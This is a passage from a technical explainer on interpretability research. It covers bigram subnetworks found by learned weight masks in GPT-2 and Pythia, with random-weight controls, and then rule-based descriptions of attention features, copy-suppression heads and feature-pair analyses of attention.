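Bigram subnetworks are intended as a starting point for studying more complex circuits, the parts of a network that do particular jobs. Researchers often test a circuit by removing it and checking that the model loses an ability. This can show that the model needs the circuit, but the circuit may still be unable to do the job alone because it may depend on features that other parts compute. To test whether it can, researchers need to run the circuit together with a small network they already understand. A bigram predictor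 suits this purpose because it is simple and makes a prediction after every possible token, whereas a circuit for subject–verb agreement only has something to predict in some sentences.

### Learning which weights to keep

Chang and Bergen used continuous sparsification. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) traces such methods to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that can match the whole network's accuracy. Later work searched for subnetworks in already trained models.

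The method leaves the model's weights as they are and learns a mask, which determines which of them to keep:

1. Each weight $w_i$ gets an adjustable number $m_i$, which starts at 0.
2. A sigmoid function turns this number into a mask value between 0 and 1, $M_i = 1/(1 + e^{-m_i/T})$, where $T$ is a temperature.
3. The model runs with $M_i w_i$ in place of $w_i$.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers $m_i$ to reduce the loss, and the temperature falls by a factor of 1.001 at every step.

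The falling temperature pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. If $T$ starts at 1, a weight with $m_i = 0.05$ has a mask value of 0.51. After 5,000 steps, the temperature is about 1/148, and the same $m_i$ gives a mask value of 0.9994, while $m_i = -0.05$ gives 0.0006. Training stops when few values remain in between, usually after 5,000 to 10,000 steps, and rounding then makes every value exactly 0 or 1.

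The loss has two terms:

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_b p(b|a) \log q_M(b) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i .$$

The first term of the loss is the cross-entropy between the true bigram probabilities $p(b|a)$ for the current token $a$ and the masked model's predictions $q_M$. The second is a sparsity penalty, $\lambda$ times the average mask value over all $N$ weights. At $\lambda = 100$, keeping another 1% of the weights adds 1 to the penalty, so it reduces the total loss only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than 1. Chang and Bergen tried eight values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,000.

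The embedding, the unembedding and layer normalization have no masks. Every subnetwork therefore contains the complete direct path.

### How many weights are enough

Chang and Bergen tested eight models and judged each subnetwork by the same correlation with bigram surprisals that they used for the direct path. They also chose one sparse subnetwork from each of five models for closer study, taking the smallest whose correlation was within 0.04 of the result without a penalty.

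| Model | Whole model | Best subnetwork | Sparse subnetwork | Weights in the sparse subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 | | |
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 7.2 million (8.5%) |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 0.983 | | |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 1.4 million (0.17%) |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.9 million (1.1%) |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.987 | 0.962 | 0.9 million (1.1%) |
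| GPT-2 medium | 0.582 | 0.985 | | |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.7 million (0.10%) |

The percentages exclude the embeddings. The correlation levelled off at roughly 10 million weights in every model, regardless of size. Without a sparsity penalty, most masks kept about half of all weights, but many of the kept weights had no effect. For example, a weight can write to a direction that no remaining weight reads.

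Ten million weights are too few to store a separate number for each bigram. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) counts about 130 million different bigrams in a web corpus split by GPT-2's tokenizer. The subnetwork can work with fewer weights because the embeddings already contain much of the information. The fitted linear map from the previous section, which reaches 0.936 in Pythia 1B, has 2,048 × 2,048 = 4.2 million entries, and the sparse subnetwork does slightly better with a third as many weights.

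The 0.17% figure excludes the embedding and unembedding weights. Pythia 1B has about 200 million of these, and the subnetwork uses all of them. If they are included, the subnetwork keeps about a fifth of the model.

A correlation of 0.959 means that a straight-line relationship accounts for 92% of the variance in the bigram surprisals. But correlation ignores scale, so surprisals that were all double the correct values would still correlate perfectly. This is probably not a serious problem, because the mask's training loss penalizes such errors, and Chang and Bergen found similar patterns when they compared cross-entropies directly.

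### Where the weights are

The first MLP contains more of the subnetwork's weights than any other MLP or attention layer. At the last checkpoint of Pythia 1B, 82.1% of the subnetwork was in MLPs and 17.9% in attention layers. Since MLPs contain two thirds of the maskable weights in this model, their share of the subnetwork is only moderately higher than expected by chance.

A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so it is odd that a bigram subnetwork uses attention at all. Most of its attention weights (11.6% of the subnetwork) are in the value and output matrices, which determine what a head outputs. Chang and Bergen suggest that these matrices may store bigram information or help produce activations suited to the other layers. The rest (6.3%) are in the query and key matrices. Some of these may keep attention on the current token. In GPT-2, a head with no query or key weights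 gives every token the same score, so it would mix the values of all earlier tokens into the prediction.

The concentration in the first MLP also appeared in randomly initialized models, which have learned no bigrams. The location alone therefore doesn't show where training stored them. Chang and Bergen suggest that early layers may receive larger gradients. That would affect both the original training and the mask search, since both use a next-token prediction loss.

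### The shift from the current token to the next

Chang and Bergen also measured how much each layer contributes to turning a vector encoding the current token into one that predicts the next token.

For a given layer, Chang and Bergen took the vectors at 128,000 tokens and fitted two linear maps, one back to the original embeddings and one forward to the vectors just before the unembedding. They then found each map's eigenvalues. A complex pair $a \pm bi$ means that the map stretches a plane by $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ and rotates it by the angle whose tangent is $b/a$. For example, a map that triples every vector in a plane and turns it by 30 degrees has the eigenvalues $2.60 \pm 1.5i$. They ignored the stretching, since a longer vector in the same direction encodes the same information, and took the median angle.

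| | Rotation to the embeddings | Rotation to the output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, before the first layer | 0.0° | 70.5° |
| GPT-2 large, after the first layer | 56.2° | 46.3° |
| Pythia 160M subnetwork, before the first layer | 0.0° | 68.5° |
| Pythia 160M subnetwork, after the first layer | 47.0° | 34.5° |

In GPT-2 large, the first of 36 layers reduces the rotation remaining to the output by about a third. After that layer, the vectors are closer by this measure to the prediction than to the current token. The bigram subnetworks make a similar jump, although it is smaller in Pythia 1B. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model rotate the vectors much less.

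The median angle doesn't capture every change of direction. In the earlier "salt" and "pepper" example, the matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 3, so the median angle is 0, even though the matrix turns the vector for "salt" by 117 degrees. The random subnetworks are also a weak baseline. One that keeps 0.10% of GPT-2 large's weights hardly changes the vectors, so almost any useful subnetwork would rotate them more.

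Chang and Bergen found the same weakness in a second comparison, which measured how similar the spread of the vectors is from layer to layer. In Pythia 1B, the bigram subnetwork reproduced both the break after the embeddings and several groups of similar layers. The random subnetwork made all layers look nearly identical because it left the vectors almost unchanged.

Evidence from larger models also suggests an early shift. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a linear correction for each layer and then applied the model's own unembedding. In two 32-billion-parameter models, the top token after the first layer already matched the full model's top token about 20% of the time. Without the correction, the two almost never matched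 until the final phase of the network. If the first layers do contain a prediction, they encode it in directions that the unembedding can't decode without the correction.

However, the correction itself may produce part of the prediction. The linear map that reached 0.936 in Pythia 1B started from the bare embeddings, before any layer. A similar map after the first layer could also produce likely next tokens that the layer hadn't computed. Comparing the 20% with the result of a correction trained on the bare embeddings would show how much the first layer adds.

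Early predictions may also be closer to unigram than to bigram statistics. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top predictions in early layers are mostly among the ten most frequent tokens, and that later layers often overturn them. This is consistent with either unigram or bigram statistics, since a very common token is also the most likely one to follow many other tokens. Chang and Bergen don't claim that a complete model makes hidden bigram predictions in its early layers. They consider the uncorrected unembedding too weak to find such predictions and a trained correction potentially too strong.

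### Bigrams that remain after the bigram stage

Language models move away from bigram predictions early in training, but their bigram subnetworks keep improving afterward. In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks reached their highest correlation around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model was closest to bigram statistics. In Pythia 160M and the retrained GPT-2 small, the delay was more than 1,000 steps. The models therefore seem to keep learning bigrams after their predictions start to depend more on context.

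Later in training, the same information takes up more weights. Chang and Bergen fitted a curve to the results at each checkpoint and estimated that 500,000 weights in Pythia 1B gave a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but 0.919 at step 143,000, the end of training. The subnetworks also spread from the first MLP into other layers, including attention.

One explanation is that later training reuses bigram weights for more complex predictions. A weight that originally helped to predict "Obama" after "Barack" might later serve other purposes too, and the subnetwork would then need extra weights to cancel the side effects. Chang and Bergen suggest that this reuse may occur, but they didn't track individual weights to test it.

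### Comparison with pruning

If bigrams are central to a model's predictions, a small subnetwork that imitates the whole model should contain many of the same weights as the bigram subnetwork. To test this, Chang and Bergen trained a second set of masks with the same method, but to match the full model's output instead of the bigram probabilities. They call the results "optimal" subnetworks.

When the penalty allowed few weights, the optimal subnetworks correlated better with bigram statistics than with the model they were meant to imitate. A very small subnetwork apparently imitates the model best by reproducing bigram statistics without using most of the context.

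The two kinds of subnetwork also shared many weights. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork contained 0.93% of the weights and the bigram subnetwork 0.17%. About 524,000 weights belonged to both. This is 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork and 15.3 times the roughly 34,000 expected by chance, given that both subnetworks are concentrated in the same parts of the model. In the other four models, the overlap was 3.8 to 12.7 times what would be expected by chance.

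This makes it unlikely that the bigram mask is one arbitrary selection among many. But the comparison doesn't account for the magnitude of the weights. If a few large weights determine most of a matrix's output, two masks could both keep them even if they were trained for different purposes. Training a third mask for an unrelated task would show how much overlap to expect from large weights alone.

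### What removal destroys

Chang and Bergen describe the bigram subnetworks as necessary and sufficient for basic next-token predictions. They tested necessity by setting the subnetwork's weights to zero, keeping the rest of the model, and measuring the loss on 1.2 million tokens of new text. This raised the loss about as much as removing a slightly larger optimal subnetwork did, and sometimes more. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size and distribution had almost no effect.

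Given the prompt "This is a sentence that", GPT-2 large without its bigram subnetwork, which held just 0.10% of its maskable weights, produced only line breaks. Without the random subnetwork, it wrote fluently about the right to be forgotten in European law. The bigram subnetwork of Pythia 1B, running alone, continued the prompt with "the most of the most popular in the first time", where each word plausibly follows the one before it but the phrase makes no sense.

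The experiment shows that these weights are important, but it doesn't show that the model failed because it had lost its bigram predictions. Most of the weights are in early layers, and every later layer uses their output. Removing the weights may therefore give the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a possible example of this from Goodfire's four-layer model. When the model had to close an angle bracket, it gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing all but one of the relevant output components in the last attention layer lowered the probability only to 0.498. Removing the remaining component essentially destroyed the prediction. Goodfire thinks this component mainly sets the typical size of the activations. Some weights in a bigram subnetwork could have a similar role, in which case removing them would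 harm every kind of prediction.

A more specific test would use text in which bigram statistics are useless, such as a random sequence of tokens repeated several times. A model with induction heads can predict the repetitions from context. If it could still do so after removing the bigram subnetwork, the damage would be specific to bigrams. This seems unlikely because the model produces only line breaks in the published samples, so it has evidently lost far more than bigram statistics.

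In Chang and Bergen's definitions, "necessary" therefore applies to language modelling in general, while "sufficient" applies to bigram prediction. They also say that the subnetworks may not be complete, because other weights in the model might be able to produce bigram predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour. If a model has a second set of bigram weights, the first isn't strictly necessary for predicting bigrams, even if removing it ruins the model for other reasons.

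### Masks on untrained layers

Tests of whether the subnetworks are sufficient have a different problem, because learning a mask is itself a form of training. The mask for Pythia 1B keeps or removes each of 805 million weights, so it can store about 100 megabytes of information. The sparse subnetwork's mask can store less, but specifying which 1.4 million weights to keep still takes about 15 million bits, or 2 megabytes. Training the mask could therefore create a bigram predictor from weights that didn't originally contain one.

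Methods for interpreting neural networks can produce convincing results even when the network is random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking for this by applying the same method to a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans similarly found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

Chang and Bergen ran this check on three models, without a sparsity penalty:

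| Weights before masking | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Everything random | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |

With trained embeddings, subnetworks of random layers correlate with bigram predictions almost as well as subnetworks of trained layers. A high correlation is therefore not evidence that training built a bigram mechanism in the layers. The direct path's correlations are much lower, so the embeddings alone don't produce the high correlation. The embeddings evidently contain the bigram information, and a learned mask can connect them through almost any sufficiently large set of weights.

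The small size of the sparse subnetworks is better evidence, because a sparse mask keeps fewer weights. With the same number of weights kept, the correlations were lower in a randomly initialized Pythia 1B than in the trained one. But the random model's embeddings were also random, which could explain the difference. The most informative comparison would apply a sparse mask to random layers with trained embeddings, but Chang and Bergen report results for that combination only without a sparsity penalty.

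They accept that the method might be too strong a probe, but argue that the first-layer rotation, the overlap with pruning and the damage from removal make an arbitrary selection of weights unlikely. The overlap and the damage are the more convincing evidence, because both are much larger than for random subnetworks and the mask's training target doesn't directly reward either. These two results show that the mask found weights the trained model relies on, but not that the model uses those weights for bigram prediction.

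### What a subnetwork says about the whole model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes a broader objection to finding subnetworks with masks alone. Goodfire's model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Keeping only six components and switching off the others raised this to 0.895. When an adversary then chose how strongly to switch each of the other components back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The small subnetwork could produce the right answer, but it left out many components that affected the prediction in the full model, including some that suppress other answers.

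A bigram subnetwork would also fail this test, though for a less troubling reason. Switching every other weight back on restores the full model, whose correlation with bigram statistics is only 0.632 in Pythia 1B. The other weights are supposed to change the predictions, because good predictions depend on context. Failing the test doesn't affect the claim that the subnetwork's weights can predict bigrams by themselves, but it does mean that their behaviour in isolation is a poor guide to what they do in the full model.

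This also complicates Chang and Bergen's proposal to add known circuits to a bigram subnetwork one at a time and check whether each has the expected effect. For example, adding an induction circuit should make the subnetwork predict repeated sequences while leaving its other predictions close to bigram statistics. Success would show that the circuit depends little on the rest of the model, but failure would be harder to interpret because the circuit might need first-layer features that the mask removed.

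Chang and Bergen presented the work at NeurIPS 2025 and released the subnetworks. No one appears to have published a replication or tried the proposed experiments since. Learned masks are still used elsewhere. For example, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* describes a method that masks the connections between components as well as the weights. All the evidence on bigram subnetworks comes from GPT-2 and Pythia models with at most about a billion parameters, so it is unknown whether 10 million weights would still be enough in a much larger model.

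## Skip-trigram rules in the heads of deeper models

Deep models also contain skip-trigrams, but only first-layer heads read bare token embeddings. The QK and OV matrices of those heads are tables of tokens, as in a one-layer model. A head in a later layer reads vectors that earlier heads and MLPs have changed. The vector at "Montreal" may by then also record that the word names a Canadian city and that "to" came before it, which a table of tokens leaves out.

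A rule for such a head therefore takes the form "[feature] … [feature] → feature", where a feature is a property that the vector at a position can have. A sparse autoencoder is a network that finds candidate features by learning to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large set. Each vector in the set represents one candidate feature, and its weight in the sum, called its activation, shows how strongly that feature is present.

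Rules about features can do more than rules about tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Part of the attention comes from a "Mary" feature at the destination and a "token after 'Mary'" feature at the source. This is the induction task, which is hard for a single layer but needs only one rule once an earlier layer has built the "token after 'Mary'" feature.

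### Scores for pairs of features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted such rules from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They used existing sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features for the heads' input vectors, and trained a new autoencoder with 2,048 features for each head's output.

Let $d_k$ be the vector of an input feature $k$, and let $u$ be the vector that detects one output feature. For a destination feature $q$ and a source feature $k$, the two scores are

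$$A(q,k) = d_q^T W_{QK}\, d_k, \qquad V(k) = u^T W_V\, d_k .$$

$A(q,k)$ and $V(k)$ correspond to the QK and OV entries, with features in place of tokens. A position usually has several active features, so the attention score between two positions is the sum of $A(q,k)$ times the two features' activations, over all pairs with one feature from each position. The output feature's activation is the attention-weighted sum of the source features' activations times $V(k)$, or zero if that sum is negative.

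If $A(q,k)$ and $V(k)$ are both positive, the head implements the rule "[k] … [q] → u", which Friedman and colleagues call a skip-gram rule. There are about 604 million pairs of input features, so they narrowed the search for each output feature:

1. Take the 100 source features with the highest $V(k)$.
2. For each of these, take the 100 destination features with the highest $A(q,k)$. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
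3. Rank the pairs by the product of the two scores, or by a gradient. The gradient measures how much the output feature's activation would change if the pair's attention score changed slightly, averaged over a small sample of text.

Computing the product requires only the weights. The gradient favours pairs that occur in real text, because a pair that never occurs has no effect on the activation.

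For one output feature in the first layer, the top source was "If" and its top destination was "then". The texts that most strongly activated this feature all fit the rule "If … then", as in "If you want to take the risk, then". Describing another feature required a longer list of pairs, with sources including "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" and destinations including "cruise", "seat" and "sober". This feature was active in many texts about cars, and any pair on the list was enough to predict that it would be active.

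The right-hand side of these rules is less complete than in an ordinary skip-trigram, because Friedman and colleagues didn't translate the output features into tokens. The rules predict when a feature is active but not which tokens it makes more likely.

### How well the rules predict

To test the rules, Friedman and colleagues randomly chose 100 output features from each head. For each feature, they took the 100 text beginnings with the highest activations and 100 random ones with an activation of zero, though an appendix gives the number as 150 of each. They used half of these text beginnings for evaluation. The rules predicted that a feature would be active if any pair on the list occurred in the text, with the destination feature at the current token.

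Precision ($P$) is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall ($R$) is the share of real activations that the rules predict. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Longer lists of rules gave a better approximation. The gradient ranking reached a higher recall with fewer pairs than the product ranking, but had lower precision. F1 was generally lower in later layers, which also needed more pairs.

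Friedman and colleagues conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, but the test is fairly easy. Half of the examples are positive, so a rule that always predicts an active feature has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. The negative examples are random texts, and few of them are near misses. If a rule confused "If … then" with "Both … then", few test examples would reveal the mistake. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evaluation favours recall over precision.

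The lower scores in later layers have several possible causes. The sparse autoencoders may have found poor features there, as Friedman and colleagues suggest. The rules also treat the outcome as decided by a single feature at each position, but attention can depend on competing factors, as when a large distance between "If" and "then" weakens a strong match between them. The features that attract attention can also differ from those that affect the output. A head might attend to the previous token because of its position, while its output depends on whether that token is an adjective. The search would miss this because it looks for source features that do both.

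### Rules about absent words

Some features depend on what the text doesn't contain. Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with a head that promotes "English" after "speaks" if the text has mentioned a Canadian city, unless the city is Montreal, where most people speak French. They write the general rule as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English" and the exception as an absence rule, "[Montreal] … speaks ↛ English".

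With invented numbers, suppose that "speaks" gives "Toronto" an attention score of 3 and "Montreal" a score of 5. "Toronto" adds 2 to the output feature at full attention, and "Montreal" subtracts 1. The first token of the text scores 0 and adds nothing, and the other tokens don't matter. The totals are then:

| Mentions before "speaks" | Total | Output feature |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto once | 1.91 | active |
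| Toronto once, Montreal once | −0.64 | inactive |
| Toronto three times, Montreal once | −0.13 | inactive |
| Toronto four times, Montreal once | 0.05 | barely active |
| Toronto ten times, Montreal once | 0.72 | active |

The second row shows the absence rule, which comes from features competing for attention. "Montreal" takes 88% of the attention, so "Toronto" has little effect.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, one feature has the rule ":// … com", so it seems to mark the end of a web address. But the token "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) and a slightly negative effect on the feature (−0.007 against 0.119). If the activations multiplied both attention scores by 100, "twitter" would get about six times as much attention as "://". Its own negative effect is tiny, so nearly all of the suppression would come from taking attention away from "://".

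Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Here, they would see many web addresses and probably wouldn't notice that Twitter's were missing.

### How common absence rules are

To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took the best source and destination pair for each output feature. They then checked whether any other source feature had a higher attention score from the same destination and a negative effect on the output. They call such a source a distractor. Their paper gives three different shares, which count different things:

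| Share | What it counts |
|---|---|
| over a fourth | features in the first layer that have an absence rule |
| over a third | skip-gram features that have at least one distractor, in a sentence about the first layer |
| a majority | skip-gram features that have a distractor, with no restriction to one layer |

The majority is compatible with the lower shares because distractors became more common in later layers. The paper doesn't explain why the other two shares differ, but it may be because one counts all features and the other counts only those with a skip-gram rule. For example, if three quarters of the first-layer features had such a rule, a third of those would be a quarter of all first-layer features.

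These shares are weak evidence of how often absence rules matter. Some features could pass the check by chance, because it has 24,576 candidates and a distractor can have any negative effect, however small. The check also uses only one pair per output feature, so it can miss distractors for the other pairs.

The measurements on text are more informative. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those examples on average. For the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also added the distractor's strongest token to the start of texts that contained the pattern. The feature's activation fell further with each added copy, up to the maximum of four. Adding unrelated words to the same texts would help show how much of the drop is specific to the distractor.

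### Rules that count

The last three rows of the "Toronto" table show that the output depends on how often the two words occur. One "Montreal" outweighs three mentions of "Toronto" but not four. Each word's scores stay the same from row to row, but the count matters because each additional "Toronto" takes a little more of the attention.

A rule can also depend on how many times a single word occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. They think heads can count like this by leaving much of their attention on the first token, as described earlier for one-layer models. But they found only a few counting rules and didn't measure how common such rules are. Their test also checks only whether a feature is active, so it wouldn't detect a rule that only makes an active feature stronger.

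### Heads that suppress copying

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head that does the reverse of copying. It is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, counting both from zero. In the text "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token is "love", which is already in the text.
2. The head attends from "and" back to "love".
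3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The destination token is "and", but the attention depends on the prediction "love" already in the vector at that position. A first-layer head couldn't follow this rule, because no earlier layer would have made a prediction.

McDougall and colleagues therefore changed the usual tables, using each token's embedding after the first MLP as the source. For the destination in the QK matrix, they used the predicted token's unembedding vector instead of the current token's embedding. In this QK matrix, 95.72% of tokens scored highest with themselves, so a prediction of "love" attends most strongly to "love". In the OV matrix, 84.70% of tokens were among the ten outputs lowered most when the head attended to them.

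GPT-2 small has tied weights, so the QK result could arise simply because the head matches similar vectors. To check this, McDougall and colleagues used the processed embeddings on both the query and key sides. The diagonal entries then stood out much less, which suggests that the head responds specifically to predictions.

They also tested the description on web text. They kept only the part of the head's output that lowered the logit of the source token, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the predictions. Restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, and restricting only the source tokens preserved 95.2%, so most of the loss came from simplifying the output.

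This is much stronger evidence than a list of large table entries, because it covers the head's behaviour on ordinary text. But it doesn't fully predict that behaviour. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much, and they don't know why models develop such heads.

Copy suppression also makes it harder to measure how important other heads are. If an experimenter removes a copying head that predicts "John", the suppressing heads suppress "John" less. This makes up for part of the loss, so the copying head seems less important than it is. In a test where GPT-2 small had to name the recipient of a gift, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation.

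### Patterns spread over heads and layers

Friedman and colleagues extracted the rules for each head separately, so if several heads implement a pattern together, each head's list contains only part of it. This seems to be common, because the replacement layers described earlier worked better when each feature could combine several heads.

Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that layers share attention features. They trained one sparse autoencoder jointly on the values of the heads in layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model, and a separate one on each layer. For the same error, the joint autoencoder needed only about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. They regard this as significant evidence that attention features span layers. But information can stay in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10. One joint feature could then replace two separate ones even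 if the heads in the two layers used the information for unrelated purposes.

Skip-trigrams may not form a distinct type of pattern either. A pure skip-trigram always promotes the same thing, so it needs only one dimension of a head's output, while copying needs many to carry many different tokens. If the two were separate types, grouping features by the combination of heads they use should produce many small groups and a few large ones. Jermyn and colleagues instead found a smooth range of group sizes. They suggest some patterns are generalized skip-trigrams, which carry more than one dimension of information.

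Jermyn and colleagues say the largest remaining problem is to explain why models attend where they do. They tried to rebuild attention patterns from simple pairs, in which each destination feature interacts with only one source feature. Nearly all of the result came from about a thousand pairs, all of them for induction. Adding more pairs didn't improve it, and the rebuilt patterns were still not accurate enough. The researchers suspect that no reasonable number of such pairs would be enough, though problems with training could also explain the failure. If they are right, a list of rules with one feature on each side will always leave out part of a head's attention.

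### Entries that come from overlap

Even a complete table of feature pairs contains many misleading entries, because the features' vectors overlap and create unwanted connections. Olah and colleagues describe these connections as interference weights.

For example, let three features A, B and C be vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose a head needs only one connection, from A at the destination to A at the source, and its matrix is $W_{QK} = d_A d_A^T$. The table of attention scores is:

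| Destination | source A | source B | source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One useful entry produces eight unwanted ones. In GPT-2 small, the 24,576 features share 768 dimensions, and each head's queries and keys have only 64 dimensions.

The largest entry in this small table is also the useful one. That is not always true in a toy model that Olah and colleagues built with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where useful and unwanted weights overlap in size. They had seen the same overlap in a language model. Removing each weight and measuring the loss would separate useful weights from unwanted ones, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic trains sets of tens of millions of features, and even 10 million features form 100 trillion pairs.

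*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests an approach that takes less computation on a toy model of this kind, with 16,384 weights between features. The method learns a ranking of all the weights, and the test keeps the top-ranked ones and sets the rest to zero. Removing many weights together accounts for interactions that removing them one by one misses. With the best version of the method, the reduced model had a lower loss than the full one, which is what removing harmful weights should achieve. This result is for a toy model, and the problem is much larger in a language model.

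Reading weights in real models gives mixed results. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that many of the strongest connections between features are meaningful, and that some also appear when researchers trace a model's computation on a particular text. But for one feature, reading the weights suggested tokens that didn't activate it when the model ran on them.

### Explaining attention in a single text

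Looking only at the features active in a particular text avoids most unwanted entries. Kamath and colleagues write the attention score between two positions in a text as a sum over pairs of active features, plus terms for biases and for what the sparse autoencoder missed. They then list the largest terms.

In the "Mary Sue" example, a second pair contributed. A feature for the name of an aunt or uncle was active at both positions and matched itself. In a similar text about "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of a chosen set of heads, and the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This required removing the feature from between 3% and 10% of all heads, partly because other heads compensated. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

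Another example resembles the conflict behind skip-trigram bugs. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow and had to answer yes or no. "Banana" is the source token, and the right output depends on whether the destination is "yellow" or "red". One group of heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" and produced a feature for plausible properties, while a different group attended from "red" to "banana" and produced a feature for statements that don't fit. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

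The same heads also responded to whether simple sums were correct, so the model doesn't need a separate pair of heads for every fact. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for heads in the first group and mostly negative for heads in the second. The first group attends when the features at the two positions match, and the second attends when they don't.

This method explains a score but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all other positions. Kamath and colleagues can list those scores too, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter, so an absence rule like the one for "twitter" could go unnoticed. The results apply only to the texts they studied, and the same heads may do other things on other texts.

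*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses additional training to make attention sparser, which reduces the number of positions to explain. In a task about opposites, five links between positions carried 80% of the influence of "large" features on the prediction "small". Features for "opposite" and "large" determined most of the keys, and features at the last token determined most of the queries. For Qwen3-1.7B, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, shows which feature pairs contribute most to the attention of the rarely active replacement heads described earlier.

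### Rules from weights in larger models

Research in 2026 has also returned to tables that can be computed without running text through the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) computed the attention score between every pair of features in the next layer's heads, for two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They then applied the softmax to each row, which removes any constant added to the whole row. Such constants made it misleading to compare scores from different rows in the one-layer tables. Llama's scores, for example, were almost all negative, but only the differences within a row affect attention.

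Liu and Deng looked for two kinds of feature. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its attention in some head to ten source features. A key hub gets, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten destination features that attend to it most. To check the tables, they removed each feature from the text that activated it most, measured the change in attention, and compared it with the change from removing another feature of similar size at the same position. Across their tests, removing a query specialist typically had 43 to 2,161 times the effect of removing the other feature, and removing a key hub had 9 to 37 times the effect.

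The weights can therefore identify features that strongly influence attention. The test doesn't confirm the individual rules, because a query specialist could have a large effect without the head attending to the ten sources in its row. The row-wise softmax also treats every feature as a separate token in one text, whereas a real text contains only a few of the features, and several of them share each position.

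The OV side seems easier to read than the QK side. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a short project on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, also made its tables without running the model. Many of the connections were at least somewhat meaningful, and the OV tables were generally clearer.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found source and destination features without a sparse autoencoder. They gave Llama 3.1-8B lists of items followed by a question about one category, such as fruits. From the last token's query $q$ and the items' keys $k$, they computed

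$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^T \mid \text{item in the category}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^T \mid \text{item not in the category}\big].$$

Anything that affects both averages equally cancels out. The rank of what remains shows how many dimensions the head uses to match the category. One dimension was enough for each of the first five categories tested. Swapping this part of the keys between a fruit and an animal, for example, moved much of the attention from one to the other.

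Some of the attention stayed where it was, so the head also used other features. The result was similar on a second task, where the prompts listed objects in boxes and asked which box held the jam. Lee and colleagues found two or three dimensions for the order of the objects and nine or ten for their identity. Swapping both the order and identity parts moved most of the attention, but part of the scores remained unexplained.

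The researcher also has to choose a feature in advance, so the method can test a suspected rule but can't list the rules a head contains. Splitting the weights into components doesn't require this choice, but it can miss features that a researcher would expect. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) found a component that was mainly active on "John" and helped a head attend to an earlier "John". It found no component specific to "Mary", the name the model had to predict in the same text.
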